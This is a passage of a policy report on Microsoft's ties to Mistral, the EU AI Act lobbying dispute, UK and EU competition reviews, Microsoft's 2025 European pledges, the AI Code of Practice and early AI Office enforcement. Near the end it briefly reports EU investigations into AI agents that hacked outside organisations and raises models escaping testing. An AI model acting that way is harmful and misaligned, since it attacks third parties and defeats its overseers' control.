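Mistral had an obvious commercial reason to oppose the rules. Models were its main product, so duties on models would have fallen on its core business, while rules on applications would mostly have fallen on its customers. Mensch told the inquiry in May 2026 that regulation favours big companies because they can absorb the cost. Mistral by then had 1,000 employees, five of whom worked on compliance. He called this manageable for Mistral but daunting for someone starting a company. He also said that American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels and win there, although Mistral itself had done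 very well in Paris.

O defended the campaign on principle when he testified a day later. He called it senseless to regulate a model based on the computing power used to train it, regardless of whether people use it to study clouds or recommend cat videos. He said the law regulates hitting people with hammers, not hammers themselves. Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, answered that a hammer doesn't decide where to strike. O also conceded that the rules were no problem for a company that had raised as much money as Mistral, but said he worried about smaller companies.

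Critics think O changed sides. As secretary of state in 2022 he had said, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He told the inquiry that his positions had not changed at all. The two statements can be reconciled, because he still supports strict rules for risky uses and told the inquiry that he regretted the delay to the high-risk duties, which affect his new company. The Observatory also reported that France's public ethics authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, but it cited no finding that he had done so. The restriction arose from his time as a minister and is unrelated to Microsoft.

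### The British decision

The CMA asked for information about the partnership on 29 February 2024, three days after the announcement. It invited public comments on 24 April, opened a formal merger inquiry on 16 May and closed it the next day, according to the CMA's *Microsoft / Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024). It had to decide whether Microsoft and Mistral had "ceased to be distinct" under the Enterprise Act 2002. The lowest level of control that counts is "material influence", the ability to affect how the other company runs its business and competes. If Microsoft lacked that, the CMA had no power to review the partnership.

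The CMA decided that Microsoft did not have material influence over Mistral. Microsoft had bought €15 million of a €120 million bond issue, in which Nvidia had invested more. At Mistral's valuation of about $2 billion, Microsoft's bonds would convert into less than 1% of its shares. Microsoft had no board seat or special veto, and could not block shareholders' resolutions. The Azure commitment covered a "relatively modest proportion" of the computing that Mistral had under contract. The distribution agreement was not exclusive, and Mistral's models were already available through Amazon and Snowflake. Thurrott's *Microsoft Partnership with Mistral AI Survives UK CMA Scrutiny* quoted Microsoft as welcoming the decision on its "fractional investment".

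The CMA examined Microsoft's influence over Mistral's commercial policy and did not look at lobbying. Its findings count against the accusation that Microsoft controlled Mistral and told it what to say. They don't show whether Mistral tried to please a future investor, because that would have happened before there was a contract for the CMA to review. Much of the evidence also came from the two companies' own submissions.

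### The EU inquiries and the bonds

The European Commission announced on 27 February 2024 that it was analysing the partnership as part of a wider review of competition in generative AI, according to the Associated Press' *Microsoft’s tie-up with French startup Mistral AI is getting antitrust review* (2024). It sent questions to several large technology companies in March. In June, Margrethe Vestager said the Commission had dropped its merger review of Microsoft and OpenAI because Microsoft had not gained control, ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal* reported. The follow-up questions she announced concerned the OpenAI agreement, according to the Dayton Daily News. There is no known decision on Mistral, and the Commission probably let the matter drop.

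Green members of Parliament had separately asked Vestager and Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft's lobbying, in breach of the rules on transparency and conflicts of interest. This was the only request for an official inquiry into the accusation itself, and no result is publicly known.

The bonds have probably become shares. Mistral raised €600 million in June 2024, in the kind of funding round that was supposed to trigger the conversion. Microsoft put no new money into the round, according to press reports cited in *Year-old LLM vendor Mistral AI raises £510m Series B*, but Chowdhry (2024), in *Mistral AI*, described Microsoft as a minor shareholder. Neither company appears to have confirmed the conversion.

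The relationship has since become much larger. Dastin reports in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal* that Microsoft agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, and that Smith said the agreement included no new financial stake. Microsoft and Mistral (2026) said Microsoft had committed to using part of Mistral's growing capacity, which makes Microsoft a large customer as well as an investor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, read the lack of new shares as "a careful answer to Brussels". The CMA had cleared the partnership only "in its current form" and listed financial dependency among the possible sources of influence, so its 2024 reasoning may not cover an agreement of this size. However, the 2026 agreement is not evidence of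 what the companies agreed in 2023.

### Records that would settle the charge

Dated drafts of the investment and distribution agreements would show when the talks began and whether anyone brought up the Act. The CMA may already have some of this information, since its decision cites a briefing paper that Microsoft sent on 4 March 2024 and answers that both companies gave in April.

The most important records would be messages from autumn 2023 between O or his colleagues and Nanna-Louise Linde's team at Microsoft. A shared draft amendment, or a request from Microsoft to hold a position, would prove coordination. If a complete set of messages contained nothing like this, the accusation would be hard to maintain. French and German notes of meetings with Mistral would show whether it had disclosed the talks. A full list of Microsoft's meetings with the negotiators would show whether its lobbying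 really faded.

Sworn testimony could help too. The French inquiry questioned O under oath for about an hour in May 2026 and asked whether his views had changed when he moved from government to Mistral, but nobody asked him about the Microsoft partnership.

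## What Microsoft promised Europe in 2025

Microsoft made two sets of promises to Europe in 2025. On 30 April, Brad Smith announced five European Digital Commitments on cloud services, data and security. They addressed whether Europe can safely run its governments and businesses on an American company's computers. Microsoft named several European laws in the April text, including the Digital Markets Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, but not the AI Act. On 31 July, the company said it would sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models.

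### The European Digital Commitments

By spring 2025 the Trump administration and the EU were disputing tariffs, and some European customers feared the dispute would disrupt their cloud services. AP's *Microsoft Pledges to Protect European Operations and Unveils Data Center Expansion* (2025) described Smith's announcement as an attempt to calm them. Directions on Microsoft (2025), which advises Microsoft customers, noted that moving out of the company's cloud is difficult and expensive, and left open whether the promises were "more theatre or reality".

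Microsoft first committed to building more data centres. It planned to raise its European capacity by 40% in two years and to expand in 16 countries. Together with recent construction, this would more than double its capacity between 2023 and 2027. If capacity exactly doubles, it grew by about 43% between 2023 and 2025, so Microsoft had already built roughly two-fifths of the increase when it announced the plan. The company also pointed to Bleu in France and Delos in Germany, where local firms offer Microsoft's technology under local control. These are business plans, and customers probably couldn't sue if Microsoft built less.

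The commitment on resilience is the most important. Microsoft promised that if any government ordered it to suspend cloud operations in Europe, it would "promptly and vigorously contest such a measure", in court if necessary. It said it would write this promise into all its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, but did not list contracts with companies, hospitals or city councils. The contract terms would bind Microsoft Corporation and all its subsidiaries. A board made up only of European nationals would oversee the European data centres. Microsoft would also keep back-up copies of its code in Switzerland, and European partners would have the legal right to use them if a court forced Microsoft to suspend operations.

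On privacy, Microsoft mostly described what it already did. It had recently finished its EU Data Boundary, which lets customers keep their data in the EU and a few neighbouring countries. Customers could already hold their own encryption keys. Microsoft's contracts already obliged it to challenge government demands for European customers' data where it had a legal basis, and to compensate customers if it disclosed data in breach of EU law. The new promise was to consult customers and strengthen these protections.

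For cybersecurity, Microsoft was appointing a deputy chief information security officer for Europe, who would be accountable for compliance with EU security laws. It also promised to have an independent auditor verify its commitments to Europe. Its commitment on competitiveness was the vaguest. Microsoft promised to improve its principles on access to AI, without saying how. It said it hosted more than 1,800 AI models, most of them open-source, and had stopped charging customers who move their data to another cloud.

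Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called Microsoft's stance constructive a few days later. According to PYMNTS, she said companies should accept the rules of the market instead of complaining that Europe targets them for being American. Her praise was for Microsoft's attitude to EU law and isn't evidence that the promises would hold in a crisis.

### What American law allows

Microsoft has its headquarters in the United States, and no contract with a European government can release it from American law. One danger is that American authorities will obtain European data under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law that lets them demand data an American provider controls, wherever the provider stores it. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would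 never go to the US government without France's agreement. He added that this had never happened.

Microsoft's April text describes the CLOUD Act more favourably, saying that the company's own litigation led Congress to guarantee its right to object to demands that conflict with EU law. But the Act's explicit right to object applies only when the other country has a special agreement with the United States, and no EU country had one in 2025. Without an agreement, Microsoft can still ask a court to take the foreign law into account, but it is less certain to succeed.

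The other danger is suspension of service, most plausibly through sanctions, which can forbid American companies to serve a particular person or organisation. The United States sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in February 2025, and he reportedly lost access to his Microsoft email. Microsoft said it never stopped serving the court itself. That difference is important, but it would not reassure an official who fears being sanctioned too.

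Microsoft answers that it is willing to fight its own government. It says it sued the executive branch four times under President Obama and won a Supreme Court decision on immigrant employees' rights during Trump's first term. That record makes its promise to litigate credible. But Microsoft promised only to contest an order, and if it lost it would have to comply.

The technical measures protect customers better. If only the customer holds the encryption key, Microsoft can hand over data only in encrypted form, at least where its services don't need to read it. The Swiss copies could let a European partner keep a service running, but the partner would also need trained staff, access to the data centres and a way to fix new security flaws.

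Microsoft quickly followed up on some of its promises. It launched a European Security Program on 4 June 2025, and on 21 July it announced work on opening up data for European commerce and culture. The data-centre target runs to 2027, so it is too early to say whether Microsoft has met it. The July 2026 agreement with Mistral gives Microsoft more computing capacity in Europe, but the target concerned its own data centres. Announcements are weak evidence that Microsoft has kept its other promises. Better evidence would be a signed government contract containing the resilience clause, the names of the European board members and of the partners with rights to the Swiss code, and the auditor's findings.

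### The Code of Practice

The European Commission published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter gives practical steps for complying with EU copyright law. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk, which have to write a framework for managing that risk and report on each model to the AI Office.

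The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. But the law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the Code creates no binding obligations of its own. The legal duties are in Articles 53 and 55 of the Act and apply whether or not a company signs. If Microsoft ignored the Code, the Commission could fine it only for breaching the Act. By signing, Microsoft therefore committed mainly to a method of compliance, though the Act also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

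Microsoft did not immediately commit to the EU's AI code of practice. On 18 July, Smith told Reuters, "I think it's likely we will sign. We need to read the documents." Foo reported in *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* that he also welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry. Google said on 30 July that it would sign, and Linde announced on LinkedIn the next day that Microsoft would too. CIO Dive (2025) quoted her as saying that Microsoft wanted to build trust in its models, support European AI and demonstrate its compliance with EU law. She also called the Act "a complex regulation that would benefit from simplification". On 1 August, the Commission listed Microsoft among some 26 signatories, Kroet reported in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*.

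Meta refused to sign the Code on the day of Smith's interview. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the Code created legal uncertainties, went far beyond the Act and would "throttle" the development of advanced models in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Both companies must still meet the Act's transparency and copyright requirements, but have to show in another way that they do.

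Microsoft accepted more than either of them. It signed all three chapters, including the one on copyright, even though authors and publishers were suing it in New York. Most of its competitors also signed all three, including Amazon, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

### Microsoft's models under the Code

The Code covers the models for which Microsoft is the provider. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language.

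Phi-4, a small model that Microsoft released in December 2024, appears to meet this test. It has 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Engineers usually estimate six operations per parameter per token, which puts Phi-4's training at about 8 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly a twelfth of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, so the safety and security chapter should not apply. Because Phi-4 was on the market before August 2025, Microsoft has until August 2027 to make it comply.

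It is harder to tell whether the safety and security duties apply to MAI-1-preview, which Microsoft released for testing in August 2025. Microsoft said it had trained the model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which at typical efficiency perform 10^25 operations in about three weeks. If the training ran longer than that at full scale, and Microsoft offers the model in the EU, the duties would presumably apply.

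The most capable models that Microsoft sells come from OpenAI. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 2 September 2026 Microsoft began offering GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity, through its Foundry platform. OpenAI has the provider's duties for that model, so Microsoft's signature is little evidence of how safe the strongest models in its catalogue are. Under the Commission's guidelines, Microsoft would normally become the provider of a modified version only if the modification used more than a third of the original training computation.

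Much of what companies produce under the Code never becomes public. They share model documentation with the AI Office on request and with firms that build on the model, and they send their safety reports to the Office. The public can learn more from the training data summaries that providers must publish. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that many companies have given only sketchy information in these summaries, or none, but does not say whether Microsoft is one of them.

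Microsoft told the New York court in September 2026 that an expert had found 24 matches with the books at issue in 8.2 million Copilot conversations. A low rate of copying would not excuse a missing summary either, because EU law, as Constantin notes, does not measure compliance by that rate.

### Simplifying the Act

Linde did not say in her announcement what she wanted to simplify. Less than four months later, the Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus, which covered both data protection and the AI Act. Microsoft (2026) welcomed the package as "a constructive step" in a two-page paper dated 30 January. It sent the paper to the German interior ministry on 5 February, according to the Bundestag lobby register. In the paper, Microsoft discusses only data protection and privacy, and takes no position on delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties.

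In the paper, Microsoft supported new rules accepting that AI developers sometimes cannot avoid sensitive personal data, but it wanted flexible safeguards. It also supported treating commercially funded research as scientific research. It doubted that web browsers could practically handle users' consent to tracking, a position that serves its interests as a browser maker. It regretted that the privacy changes did not go further.

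Two days earlier, BSA (2026) had welcomed the Commission's plans to simplify the AI Act, though its paper doesn't show what Microsoft asked for. Agence Europe's *Two European NGOs denounce stranglehold of US giants behind digital simplification ‘omnibus’* reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the package deregulation and saw the influence of large technology companies in it. Microsoft's paper gives some support to their view on data protection. On the AI Act, these papers show that Microsoft favours simplification in general, but they don't show that it asked for the delay.

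The AI part of the package became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Most high-risk duties were due to apply six days later. For stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. This gives Microsoft and its customers 16 more months to prepare.

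The new law was meant to simplify the rules, but it also adds prohibited practices and gives the AI Office more power. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that, with some exceptions, the Office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and AI in very large online platforms and search engines. This puts more of Microsoft's business under the Office's supervision, because Microsoft builds products on its own models and owns LinkedIn and Bing, which the Commission has put in those two categories.

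### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models, require companies to correct problems and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2025 was about $282 billion, so 3% would be about $8.5 billion.

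The Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers, which the European Commission calls its "first tool of choice" and had held for a year before its powers began. The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A team that small has to rely heavily on what companies tell it, which gives a cooperative signatory like Microsoft some influence over how the rules work in practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argued that the Office's first months of enforcement would shape whether companies treat the Code as "a serious compliance framework or a voluntary gesture".

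Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright, choosing those that had not published the training data summary or had not answered informal questions. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine.

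Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not written to some providers because it was already in close contact with them, so a company that received nothing may have been answering the same questions informally. Microsoft could be in either group.

By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the cases raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked both companies in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The answers matter to Microsoft because it sells OpenAI's models to European customers.

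In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers called for the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies report about their training computation and test results, because the strictest duties currently depend on companies' own declarations.
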